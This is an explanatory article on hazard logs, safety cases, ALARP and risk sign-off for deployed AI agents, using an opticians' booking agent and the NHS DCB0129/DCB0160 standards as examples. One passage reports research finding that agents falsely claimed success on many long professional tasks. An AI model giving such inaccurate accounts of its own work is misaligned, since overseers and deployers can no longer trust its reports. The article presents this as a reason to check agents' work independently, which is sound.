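# Hazard logs, safety cases and risk sign-off for deployed AI agents

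## What a hazard log, a safety case and a sign-off are

Hazard logs, safety cases and risk sign-offs are records that help an organisation decide whether a system is safe enough to use, and later show how it decided. Engineers developed them for nuclear plants, aircraft and other equipment that can kill people. Hospitals and AI developers now use versions of them for AI, including AI agents, which produce text and also take actions through tools or other software, such as issuing a refund or placing an order.

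Suppose a company with forty high-street opticians has bought such an agent. It answers customers by phone and chat, and can book, move and cancel their eye examinations in the company's diary. The demonstration went well, and somebody at the company now has to decide whether the agent may go live, knowing that it will sometimes cancel the wrong appointment.

A wrong cancellation is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Harm is the damage the company wants to prevent, and the worst harm here is medical. A customer who books because of sudden flashes of light may have a detaching retina, and can lose the sight in that eye if the examination comes days late. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A control is a measure that reduces the likelihood or the severity, such as a text message that the customer must answer before a cancellation takes effect. The risk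 that remains with the controls in place is the residual risk, which the company accepts when it lets the agent go live.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds the term "hazardous event" for an event that can cause harm. In that usage, the agent's power to cancel is the hazard, and each wrong cancellation is a hazardous event. The difference matters little as long as everyone who writes in the log uses the terms the same way. The definition of harm matters more. The paper describes safety engineers as looking for physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. The same wrong cancellation might also cost the customer a £30 missed-appointment fee, which an engineer working from those definitions would have no reason to record.

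A hazard log is an up-to-date record of each hazard and its causes, controls, risk ratings, owner and status. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A sign-off is an authorised person's recorded decision to accept the residual risk and allow deployment. The supplier, which makes the agent, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the opticians), both contribute to these records.

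### An entry in the hazard log

The company's entry for the wrong cancellation might look like this. The figures are invented, and the entry uses plain words instead of a scoring matrix like the NHS's, a type of matrix that has critics.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | H-07 |
| Hazard | The agent cancels an appointment that the customer still needs |
| Causes | The agent treats "I can't do the morning" as a request to cancel; it picks the wrong one of two customers with the same name; the diary software answers late and the agent repeats the command against another booking |
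| Effect | The slot goes to someone else, and the customer arrives to find no appointment |
| Harm | A customer with a detaching retina sees an optometrist days late and permanently loses the sight of one eye |
| Initial rating | Severity major; likelihood occasional; level of risk unacceptable |
| Controls | (a) The diary software holds every cancellation until the customer answers a text message naming the date and branch. In place; owner: head of software. (b) The agent has no permission to cancel appointments marked urgent and passes those customers to staff. In place; owner: head of software. (c) Branch staff phone every customer who cancels and does not rebook within a day. Planned; owner: head of branches |
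| Evidence that the controls work | (a) 300 test conversations, ten runs each, on the model version of 2 March: the agent sent a wrong cancellation in 21 of 3,000 runs, and the diary software held all 21. (b) 200 direct attempts to cancel urgent appointments: the software refused every one. (c) None yet |
| Residual rating | Severity major; likelihood remote; level of risk tolerable, provisional until control (c) is in place |
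| Owner | Operations director |
| Status | Open |

Twenty-one out of twenty-one is not quite conclusive. After n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, or one in a thousand for 3,000 runs. Ten runs of the same conversation are not fully independent, so the real upper bound is higher. If customers make 2,000 cancellation requests a week, the tests alone can't rule out a couple of wrong cancellations every week. The safety case therefore has to justify the word "remote" with more than the test count, by explaining how the diary software works and how few of those customers have an urgent problem that nobody has marked as urgent.

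The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) gives detailed public rules for keeping such a log, written for teams that buy and run military equipment. The log covers accidents that could happen as well as those that have. Only one administrator can edit it, and everyone else can read it. Each control has its own owner, because a single hazard may require the contractor to change the design, the trainers to teach something new and the users to change a habit. Reports drawn from the log must separate controls already in place from those still planned. A hazard stays open, and the claim that its risk is low enough stays provisional, until someone confirms that every action is complete, which is why H-07 is open. The ministry acknowledges that some people find the name misleading, because the log also holds accidents, controls and justifications.

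The ministry also tells its teams not to delete hazards. When a hazard stops being relevant, the administrator closes it, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records the justification. The log is meant to show which decisions people made, when and why. It may be used in legal proceedings, and it can help people who build something similar later. The rule also helps when an agent's permissions change. At launch the opticians' agent cannot take payments, so the company closes the entry "agent charges the wrong card" as out of scope. Nine months later the marketing team wants the agent to collect deposits. Whoever widens the permission can find the old entry and see the assumption that made the hazard irrelevant. If someone had deleted it, the company would have to start the analysis again, and an investigator could not tell whether anyone had thought of the problem.

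A general risk register differs from a hazard log in that its entries apply to any agent. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) contains such a register for AI agents, with risks such as "Insufficient alignment of LLM behaviour" (an LLM is a large language model, the text-producing core of most current agents). It lists graded controls for each risk, such as logging all of the model's inputs and outputs for review, or giving the agent's access credentials the minimum privileges. The opticians could use the register to remind themselves of possible causes, but it could not replace H-07. Its entries do not show how a misunderstood sentence could lead to a patient going blind in one eye, or include a test of whether the control worked in this company's diary.

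An incident log, by contrast, covers only what has already happened. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022) treats recording accidents, incidents and near misses as a separate duty, meant to keep the risk assessments valid. If the agent wrongly cancels Mrs Shah's examination in June, the event goes into the incident log, and someone then reopens the likelihood rating in H-07. Near misses matter more than usual here, because counting the wrong cancellations that the diary software holds back gives a measure of how often the agent errs.

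### The safety case

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Because the definition requires a specific application and environment, nobody can write such a case for a language model in the abstract. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) holds that engineers must assess a general-purpose model as part of the wider system that uses it for a specific task. The opticians' top claim would be roughly that this agent, on this model version, with permission to book, move and cancel non-urgent appointments at these forty branches, is safe enough for customers to use. An agent that also sent referrals to hospitals would need a different argument, even if the software were identical.

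Smaller claims support the top claim, each with its own evidence. The Ministry of Defence ranks the ways of arguing from evidence to a claim. It puts deductive argument first, where the conclusion must follow from the evidence. For example, the diary software refuses any cancellation that lacks the customer's reply, so no wrong cancellation can go through without that reply, whatever the agent does. Inductive argument comes second and extrapolates from the evidence. The agent sent a wrong cancellation in 21 of 3,000 test runs, so it will probably do so at a similar rate with real customers. Judgement comes last, as when an optometrist testifies that the list of symptoms that mark an appointment as urgent is complete enough.

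Laying the argument out like this shows that its weak point is the customer, because some people will answer "yes" to the text without reading it. The deductive step is sound, but it doesn't establish the conclusion the company wants. For that, the company needs either evidence about how often customers confirm without reading or another control behind the text message, which the phone call, control (c), provides.

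The full safety case is the collection of argument and evidence, and it changes continually. People sign a safety case report, which summarises the case as of a given date. The Ministry of Defence wants its staff to keep trying to refute the case throughout the system's life, and to question all of it when new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted. It also treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case.

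British nuclear operators first adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, as regulators moved from prescribing rules to setting goals and letting operators show how they met them. Safety cases later spread to offshore oil, the railways and, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, high-rise housing. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. A familiar failure, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", is that the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

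### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires residual risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", usually shortened to ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The owner could leave out a precaution only by showing that the money, time and trouble were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

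The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, explains the test to its new staff with two extremes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. The test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the presumption favours the precaution. Suppose the opticians' phone calls would cost £30,000 a year and the company values the harm they prevent at £20,000. Cost-benefit analysis would reject the calls, but under ALARP the company should probably make them, since a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. Having a member of staff approve every cancellation at every branch might cost £900,000 for much the same benefit, and the company could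 reasonably refuse. Where the line falls between those figures is a matter of judgement. HSE has no formula, and holds only that the greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be to justify leaving out a precaution.

When judging whether a risk is ALARP, HSE disregards whether a particular company can afford a measure, because otherwise poorer firms could lawfully run more dangerous workplaces. ALARP does not mean zero risk. HSE tells its staff that harm will sometimes occur even where a company has done everything required, and that only stopping the activity would remove the risk entirely.

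In most workplaces, comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it doesn't require a calculation, because an inspector can check the company's precautions against recognised good practice. When a technology is too new to have established good practice, HSE goes back to first principles and weighs the risk against the sacrifice directly. Agents that run an appointment diary seem much closer to the second case, which makes the judgement harder and the written reasoning more important.

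ALARP works alongside acceptability criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for which levels of risk may be accepted and by whom. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021) sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A tolerable risk passes only if the team has also shown that it is ALARP. An unacceptable risk fails even if it is ALARP, unless there are exceptional reasons for going ahead. Teams may set stricter criteria for risks to the general public than for risks to trained staff who work with the equipment. The stricter criteria would apply to the opticians' customers, who did not choose to deal with an agent. The ministry also warns against changing the criteria as a first response when a system fails them.

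Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, HSE counts only risks to health, safety and welfare, so the test does not cover some harms an agent can cause, such as the £30 fee.

### Writing, approving and accepting

A sign-off involves at least three jobs: writing the argument, approving the record and accepting the risk. A single signature can easily be taken to cover all three, so the Ministry of Defence gives its verbs fixed meanings. To "agree" a safety case report is to say that it fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows. To "endorse" it is to say that it meets policy, procedure and good practice. To "authorise" it is to say that it may be issued and that the signatory accepts responsibility. Somebody could therefore honestly agree and endorse a report that concludes the system is dangerous.

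At the opticians, the supplier's engineers and the company's project manager would write the argument. They should involve users, as the ministry says its contractors should, because users know things about operational safety that designers don't. A receptionist may know that customers with a detaching retina often ring up about "specks". The head of quality, who has no stake in the launch date, would then check that the entries are complete, the tests took place and the open actions are marked as open, and approve the record. The operations director would accept the risk, because that job belongs to someone who can delay the launch or find £30,000 for the phone calls, and the head of quality can do neither. If the company launches on the head of quality's signature alone, its record is accurate, but nobody with the power to change the risk has accepted it.

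Before anyone accepts a risk, the Ministry of Defence wants confirmation that the team has done all that is reasonably practicable to reduce it, both hazard by hazard and in total, and that the risk is now either broadly acceptable or tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The total matters because forty hazards that are each tolerable can add up to an intolerable risk for the agent as a whole.

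The person who will run the system, whom the Ministry of Defence calls the duty holder, makes the final decision about using it, even if the safety case concludes that it is not safe enough. Advice from a regulator or specialist does not shift responsibility away from the project. In military aviation, *RA1210 Issue 9* makes named duty holders the owners of risks to life, for which they "shall always remain Accountable". Under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 105 Safety Risk Management* (2026), the accountable person remains accountable when a contractor does the risk management. Other sectors use different titles and divide the work differently (in the NHS in England, a registered clinician approves the records), but an agent's deployer faces the same question of who signs to accept the risk.

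### What makes agents harder to cover

An agent like the opticians' consists of a language model inside ordinary software, often called a harness. The harness runs a loop in which the model chooses an action and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this loop distinguishes an agent from a single prompt. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the risks of such agents as especially hard to manage, because the model's unpredictability compounds from one decision to the next.

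The first difficulty is that agents act. A receptionist who sends cancellations drafted by a chatbot will catch some of its errors, but when an agent sends them itself, those errors reach the diary unchecked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for one.

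An agent can also get different results on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models through two sets of tasks, one of them a simulated airline service desk where agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. They ran each task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero where the settings allowed, and the results still differed. They measured consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it measures steadiness separately from skill. A success rate of 90 per cent scores only 0.64. Consistency was modest for all the models, and larger models were often no steadier than smaller ones. Many models also did worse when a customer's request was reworded without changing its meaning, although most coped well with broken tools and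 changed data formats. The weakness with rewording matters more for H-07, because customers often phrase the same request differently.

A single test run can hide how unreliable an agent is. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found that agents operating a computer solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent on all ten. More recent models show the same gap. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 180 passes by five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that in 68 of them at least one of five runs of the same task failed. The evidence row of a hazard log therefore needs results from repeated runs. The team should also set the pass mark before testing, as *Agent Reliability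 Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent scored.

The agent's own report is also poor evidence. On a second benchmark, of long professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues re-graded the saved work and compared it with each agent's closing message. Depending on the model, the agent had falsely reported success on between 17 and 55 of 97 tasks. They do not infer that the agents knew their reports were false. The opticians' testers should therefore check the diary for the appointment and not rely on the agent's confirmation.

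Tools and permissions also change after the sign-off. A renamed field in the diary software may make the agent less reliable at something it already does. A new permission is more serious because it adds hazards that are not in the log, and an administrator can grant one in a minute. The Ministry of Defence already treats a change in a system's role or operating environment as grounds for revising the safety case, and it warns that later modifications can invalidate an earlier acceptance of risk. Those rules suit agents well, but people know when they are modifying a tank, and someone who ticks a box in an agent's settings page may not realise that a safety case depends on it.

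The hardest change to manage is one the supplier makes. A supplier that hosts the model can replace it while the agent is in use, and a model that is better overall may be worse at handling a hazard in the log. In tests by Sediqin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 varied less from run to run than its predecessor, Opus 5, on command-line tasks, and more on professional ones. The samples are small and most of these differences are within the margin of error, but they give a deployer no grounds for assuming that old test results apply to a new model. The opticians can ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes, and can rerun the 300 conversations after each change. If the supplier replaces the 2 March version on 9 March and nobody reruns the conversations, the evidence in H-07 describes an agent the company no longer uses, although the operations director is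 still responsible for the current one.

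## The NHS standards: who approves the record and who accepts the risk

The NHS in England has separate standards for the supplier and the deployer. DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to organisations, such as hospitals, that use them with patients. (DCB stands for the Data Coordination Board, which approved the current versions.) Each organisation keeps its own hazard log, writes its own safety case and appoints its own clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who runs the safety process.

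The NHS introduced the standards in 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The release history in NHS England's *DCB0129* (2018) shows that the suppliers' standard had reached version 4 by 2013. The current versions of both standards date from June 2018. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) explains that this revision extended the standards to medical devices that use software, because of new EU device law and evidence that such devices needed a clinical risk assessment. The revision came several years before agents built on language models. NHS England accepts that the current versions do not deal adequately with AI, and its consultation on new ones closed in September 2026.

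Suppose the supplier of the opticians' booking agent also sells it to an NHS hospital. The hospital's eye clinic gives injections for wet macular degeneration, a disease that can permanently destroy central vision if treatment comes late. The supplier knows how often its agent mistakes one caller for another, but not that this clinic keeps injections and routine checks in the same diary, or that many of the patients cannot read a text message. The opticians' main control, the confirmation text, would fail for the patients whose sight is most at risk. The hospital therefore has to assess the agent again in its own setting.

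The hospital starts from the supplier's work. The supplier must give the hospital its safety case report and point out any transferred controls, which are those it has left the hospital to put in place. For example, the agent may refuse to cancel any appointment marked as an injection, but somebody at the clinic has to mark it. If nobody does, the supplier's safety case relies on a control that doesn't exist. Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, advises hospitals in the guide *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* always to ask for the supplier's documents and any transferred controls.

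### From the plan to decommissioning

Under DCB0160, the hospital first writes a plan that names the people involved and sets the criteria for acceptable risk, before anyone rates a hazard. Each organisation writes its own criteria. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys (TEWV), an NHS mental health trust, sets out its own in its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023). The trust accepts a residual risk that is low or moderate. It accepts a significant risk if it can show that it has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and a high or very high risk only exceptionally.

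The team then defines the scope and intended use. For the eye clinic, this might be booking, moving and cancelling outpatient appointments by phone for adults, with no advice about symptoms. Callers will still mention symptoms, so the team has to decide what the agent should do when that happens. For example, a patient who rings to change a date might add that straight lines have started to look bent, which is a warning sign.

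Teams usually identify hazards in a workshop. TEWV uses a structured "what if" technique, in which a mixed group works through questions about how the system could go wrong. At the eye clinic, somebody might ask what happens if the caller is the patient's daughter. The result depends heavily on who attends. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018) by NHS Digital, then the health service's IT body, and the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB) covers their national standard for children's health records. Its hazard workshop was a three-hour online meeting of five people: the clinical safety officer, a safety engineer, a GP, a paediatrician and a business analyst. They agreed that the seven hazards from an earlier assessment were enough to analyse. The attendance list includes no health visitor or school nurse, though both work with these records.

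Next, the team estimates the severity and likelihood of each hazard, then evaluates the estimate against the criteria in the plan. A hazard that doesn't meet the criteria needs controls, and the team has to consider whether a control creates new hazards. For example, if the eye clinic replaces the text message with an automated phone call, the change helps patients who can't read a screen but creates a problem for those who are hard of hearing.

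The team must then check that each control is in place and works, and rate the hazard again. If the residual risk is still unacceptable and no further control is practicable, the standards call for a clinical risk-benefit analysis to determine whether the system's benefits to patients outweigh that risk. Unlike the ALARP test, this analysis counts only clinical benefits and leaves money out. The hospital could argue that the agent answers patients with sudden symptoms at two in the morning, when they now reach a recorded message, but it could not count the savings on receptionists' salaries. At TEWV, if the clinical benefits don't justify an unacceptable risk, the project has to wait until the team has added further controls.

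Once top management has authorised deployment, TEWV monitors for problems through its IT service desk and clinical incident reporting system, and updates the safety documents in response. Its manual treats changes by the supplier separately from changes by the trust. This is useful for an agent because the hospital may hear about a new model only if the supplier tells it. The process also covers decommissioning, because switching a system off can harm patients too. If the eye clinic withdraws its agent, patients it had promised to call back with a new date may drop out of treatment without anyone noticing.

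### Rating a hazard

The NHS's usual scales for severity and likelihood appear in the safety case report by NHS Digital and PRSB. The same matrix appears in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*. Severity depends on the injury and whether it affects one patient or several.

| Severity | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (none) | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury with no early recovery expected |
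| Major | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury with no early recovery expected | Severe injury with early recovery expected; severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery expected; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with no early recovery expected; significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury with no early recovery expected; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with early recovery expected; minor psychological upset; inconvenience |
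| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery expected; minor psychological upset; inconvenience; anything negligible | (none) |

A harm's severity rating rises one class when more than one patient suffers it, but rises no further as the number grows, so two deaths and two hundred deaths have the same rating. The step from one patient to several matters a good deal for agents because, after a bad model update, an agent may misread the same phrase from every caller who uses it, whereas a receptionist who mishears it affects one caller. Before rating a wrong cancellation "major", the team should ask whether one fault could affect several patients in the same week.

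The matrix combines severity with likelihood to give a score from 1 to 5.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (certain or almost certain) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (not certain, but expected in most cases) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (possible) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (could occur, but usually will not) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
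| Very low (negligible or nearly so) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 5 is unacceptable. At 4, the team must eliminate the hazard or add controls. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the team may accept the risk only when further reduction is impractical. At 2, the team may also accept the risk if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test, laxer than HSE's "gross disproportion" test. A score of 1 needs no action. A catastrophic hazard cannot score below 3, so even if it is very unlikely, someone has to explain why the organisation cannot reduce the risk further.

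Invented figures for the eye clinic's wrong cancellations show how the rating works. Callers make 500 cancellation requests a week, and the agent gets 0.7 per cent of them wrong, the rate in the opticians' tests. That makes 182 wrong cancellations a year. If one in 200 of those leads to a patient permanently losing sight, the clinic should expect about 0.9 such patients a year, or a 60 per cent chance of at least one. The severity is major and the likelihood high, which gives an initial score of 4, so the clinic has to add controls. It passes all cancellation requests from injection patients to a nurse, and has staff phone the other callers before a cancellation takes effect. If tests show that these controls prevent 95 per cent of the harm, the clinic should expect one case in about 22 years, which makes the likelihood low and the residual score 3.

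The clinic can accept a risk rated 3 only if reducing it further is impractical. The obvious way to reduce it is to stop the agent cancelling appointments, so the clinic would have to show why that is impractical. Perhaps patients who can't cancel in the evening fail to turn up, and others then wait longer for their injections. If the clinic has no such evidence, it should remove the agent's permission to cancel.

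A different unit would have changed the result. The figures above count harm per year, but the published likelihood scale doesn't specify a time period or a number of occasions. Counted per call, the same harm occurs about once in 29,000 requests before any controls, which a team could reasonably call negligible. The initial score would then be 2, and the clinic might add no controls. Clinicians rating a system they use a few times a day may never notice the ambiguity, but for an agent that takes thousands of calls, it can determine whether the risk is judged acceptable. The plan should therefore set the period before the workshop starts.

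The matrix can also give the same score to controls that differ greatly in effectiveness. If the nurse and the phone calls stopped only 75 per cent of the harm, the clinic should expect a case about every four years. The likelihood would be medium, and the score would still be 3. The hazard log therefore needs to include the estimate and its evidence next to the score.

Real entries can be much thinner than this. NHS Digital and PRSB rated the hazard "incorrect patient identified and given treatment" at 4 before controls and 3 after. The controls were a national recommendation to identify patients by NHS number, a link to the database that holds those numbers, and encouraging clinicians to use it. The report justifies accepting a 3 by arguing that the severity cannot change and that the likelihood is already as low as the framework allows. It cites no figures for how often clinicians pick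 the wrong record, with or without the controls. The score of 3 also assumes that other organisations will successfully put the controls in place, which the report states as a condition of its conclusion. The score is better read as a forecast than a finding, partly because the report covers a standard for records and not a working system.

Even the initial score is hard to compare across organisations. The official implementation guidance lets teams count "existing controls", meaning those already in place that will remain afterwards. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, criticises the standard for not defining the term and reports that the contents of these columns vary enormously between organisations. One hospital might count the nurse who already checks the injection list as an existing control and start at 3, while another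 might leave the nurse out and start at 4. Even if their safeguards are identical, the second hospital's controls appear to have reduced the risk more. An agent makes scoring harder because it often replaces the person who was the existing control. If the receptionist used to notice that a caller sounded confused, the hospital can't count that check once the agent has replaced the receptionist.

### Approving the record and accepting the risk

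The clinical safety officer approves every version of the hazard log and each safety case report. Under clause 2.2.2 of DCB0160, top management authorises the deployment and accepts the residual clinical risk. Top management means the people who direct the organisation and are accountable for it as a whole. The Ministry of Defence's terms for these roles would be agreeing and endorsing for the officer, and authorising for top management.

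The eye clinic's officer should therefore approve a sound report even if it finds the agent too dangerous to use, and refuse a favourable one that leaves out the patients who can't read a text. At TEWV the officer must make sure the conclusions are objective and based on the available evidence, tell top management about any unacceptable hazard, and recommend whether the system should go live. Top management makes that decision and can reject the advice.

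The officer must be a clinician because much of the evidence is clinical. An engineer can measure how often the agent cancels the wrong appointment, but it takes clinical knowledge to judge how a fortnight's delay affects a patient halfway through a course of injections. TEWV requires the officer to have current professional registration, clinical experience and knowledge of risk management. It also bars the officer from having delivery objectives that conflict with giving objective advice, or could appear to. For example, an officer whose appraisal depends on launching by April would have a reason to accept a low risk rating.

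TEWV's manual doesn't ask the same of the people who accept the risk. The trust gives the role of top management to its chief clinical information officer and deputy chief information officer, who presumably also want its IT projects to succeed. The chief clinical information officer sits on the clinical risk management team with the safety officer, and is one of the two people the team takes its problems to. A separate committee approves or rejects safety cases in which a high risk remains after mitigation. The manual makes top management accountable, but a patient's family might still have trouble finding out whether an executive or the committee had accepted a particular high risk. Another group checks before deployment that a safety case has been "considered / commenced or approved". Read literally, that wording would allow a system to pass the check with a safety case that someone has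 only just started.

None of this breaches the standards, which leave such arrangements to each organisation. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 3* (2025) calls the requirements on top management surprisingly light. They cover resources, staff competence and authorisation, but don't require anyone to govern the safety process as a whole. The clinical safety officer is responsible for making sure that people follow the process, which Safehand considers a poor substitute for formal governance. Safehand is a consultancy that sells safety services, so it stands to gain if organisations need more of them, but its objection seems right. An officer who finds that the hospital has skipped a step can complain to top management, but top management may have caused the problem by rushing.

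The supplier's duty under DCB0129 is narrower. Its own clinical safety officer approves its hazard log and safety case report, and its management authorises the product. The supplier must reduce the product's risks to an acceptable level and tell the hospital what it needs to know. It cannot accept the residual risk for the hospital, because it does not control the clinic's diary or staffing, and the two organisations may have different criteria. A risk that the supplier considers acceptable across all its customers may be too high for a clinic whose patients are losing their sight. If the supplier replaces the model, it must reconsider its safety case, and the hospital must decide whether it still accepts the risk.

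Anyone making such a decision also has to settle who the risk must be acceptable to. *Acceptability and Ownership of Risk*, a chapter in a health IT textbook, describes this question as difficult. The patient who would lose their sight does not sign off on the risk, so the NHS has a clinician check the reasoning on patients' behalf and requires an identifiable executive to accept the result. How well this works depends on how well those two people do their jobs.

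### Which harms count

Under both standards, harm covers death, physical injury, psychological trauma and "damage to the health or well-being of a patient". Clinical risk covers only harm to patients, and the standards exclude financial risk from it. TEWV also sends security, privacy and confidentiality questions to other departments.

Some incidents fall only partly within these limits. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a patient that her appointment is today. She spends £38 on a 40-mile train journey and finds the clinic closed. The wasted day is at least an "inconvenience", which is in the lowest class of the severity scale, but the method doesn't cover the £38. If the agent confuses two patients and tells a caller about someone else's diagnosis, the information governance team handles the breach of confidentiality, but any psychological trauma to the patient is a clinical harm and belongs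 in the hazard log. A hospital that keeps only the hazard log will miss the breach, so somebody has to make sure that the clinical safety and information governance teams tell each other about such incidents.

Harm to staff is also missing, which is one of the main differences from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. Shahidipour explains that ISO 14971 covers risks to users and the environment as well as patients. If the agent put every angry caller through to one receptionist, a manufacturer working to ISO 14971 would have reason to consider the effect on that receptionist, unlike a team following DCB0160.

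ISO 14971 is addressed mainly to the manufacturer and requires it to share less with the hospital than DCB0129 does. The manufacturer must disclose the residual risks in the instructions, manual or labelling, but may keep its risk management file to itself. Under DCB0129, the hospital receives the whole safety case report, so its clinicians can see the argument and disagree with it. ISO 14971 requires a suitable clinician to take part in the work but has no equivalent of DCB0129's clinical safety officer. Where DCB0129 also applies, a manufacturer that has completed ISO 14971 must still meet it but can reuse much of the analysis.

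According to Shahidipour, the DCB standards cover software that is itself a medical device only if it forms part of a health IT system, as a drug interaction checker does inside an electronic prescribing system. They don't cover such software if it stands alone, even when the NHS uses it, and they don't cover software built into a physical device, such as an insulin pump. A hospital could therefore change whether the standards cover an AI tool by connecting it to the patient record or disconnecting it, even if the tool's output stays the same.

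### What the law requires

The statutory duty attached to the current versions of the standards falls short of making them compulsory, though people in the NHS often describe them that way. TEWV's manual describes them as mandated "without exception", and NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* calls compliance mandatory under the Act.

The NHS publishes DCB0129 and DCB0160 as information standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The Act originally required public health and care bodies to "have regard" to such standards. NHS England explains in *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* that these bodies had to consider a standard but could depart from it if they could justify doing so. It gives inconsistent adoption as a reason for strengthening the law. In a committee debate recorded in Hansard (2025), a speaker cited the Royal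 National Institute for Deaf People, which expected that making standards mandatory, including the one on accessible information, would have a powerful impact.

Parliament has strengthened section 250 of the 2012 Act in two stages. On 7 July 2025 a provision of the Health and Care Act 2022 came into force and changed the duty on information standards from "have regard" to "must comply", for private providers as well as public ones. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the section to IT providers. The definition of an IT provider includes a firm that gives its software away, if the software is for use in health or adult social care in England. Regulations may allow whoever publishes a standard to waive compliance, in whole or in part.

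This duty does not currently require hospitals to comply with DCB0160, although someone who read only the amended section could easily conclude that it does. NHS England states that bodies exercising health and care functions must continue to have regard to the current standards, and that future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers. BIVDA's *NHS* (2025), a notice to members of the trade association for diagnostics companies, gives the same reading for all earlier information standards, with the old duty lasting until the NHS revokes or republishes them.

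NHS England also makes compliance with mandatory information standards a condition of NHS providers' licences, so an NHS hospital may have less freedom than the Act alone would give it. Suppliers usually encounter DCB0129 when they try to sell to the NHS, because buyers routinely check for compliance during procurement. Until a revised standard binds suppliers directly, the eye clinic's surest way to get the safety case report is to require it in the purchase contract.

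## Missing and misleading safety records: the NHS survey and the Nimrod aircraft

A hospital's right to see a supplier's safety case report is of little use if nobody there asks for it. In 2025, NHS organisations in England had no documented safety assessment for about 70 per cent of the digital technologies they reported on. A safety record can also mislead the organisation that has it. The Ministry of Defence's project team had accepted a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died.

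### What NHS organisations could produce

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) collected the NHS figures for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* through freedom of information requests, which public bodies must answer unless an exemption applies. In February and March 2025 they wrote to 239 organisations: NHS trusts, including ambulance trusts, and the integrated care boards that plan local services. They asked each one how many health technologies it used, and how many of those had a safety case report from the supplier (DCB0129), the deployer (DCB0160), both or neither.

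By June, 204 organisations (85 per cent) had replied, and 178 of them had given a total number of technologies. These totals added up to 14,747. A product that thirty hospitals use counts thirty times, which is appropriate here because each hospital needs its own safety case.

| Safety case reports held | Technologies | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's and deployer's | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
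| Supplier's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The paper's claim that more than 10,000 technologies lack documented assurance is an extrapolation. The organisations that answered every question reported 5,982 such technologies, and the researchers applied roughly the same rate to the rest. The true number could well be higher, since some organisations declined to answer, saying they had no central register of clinical systems.

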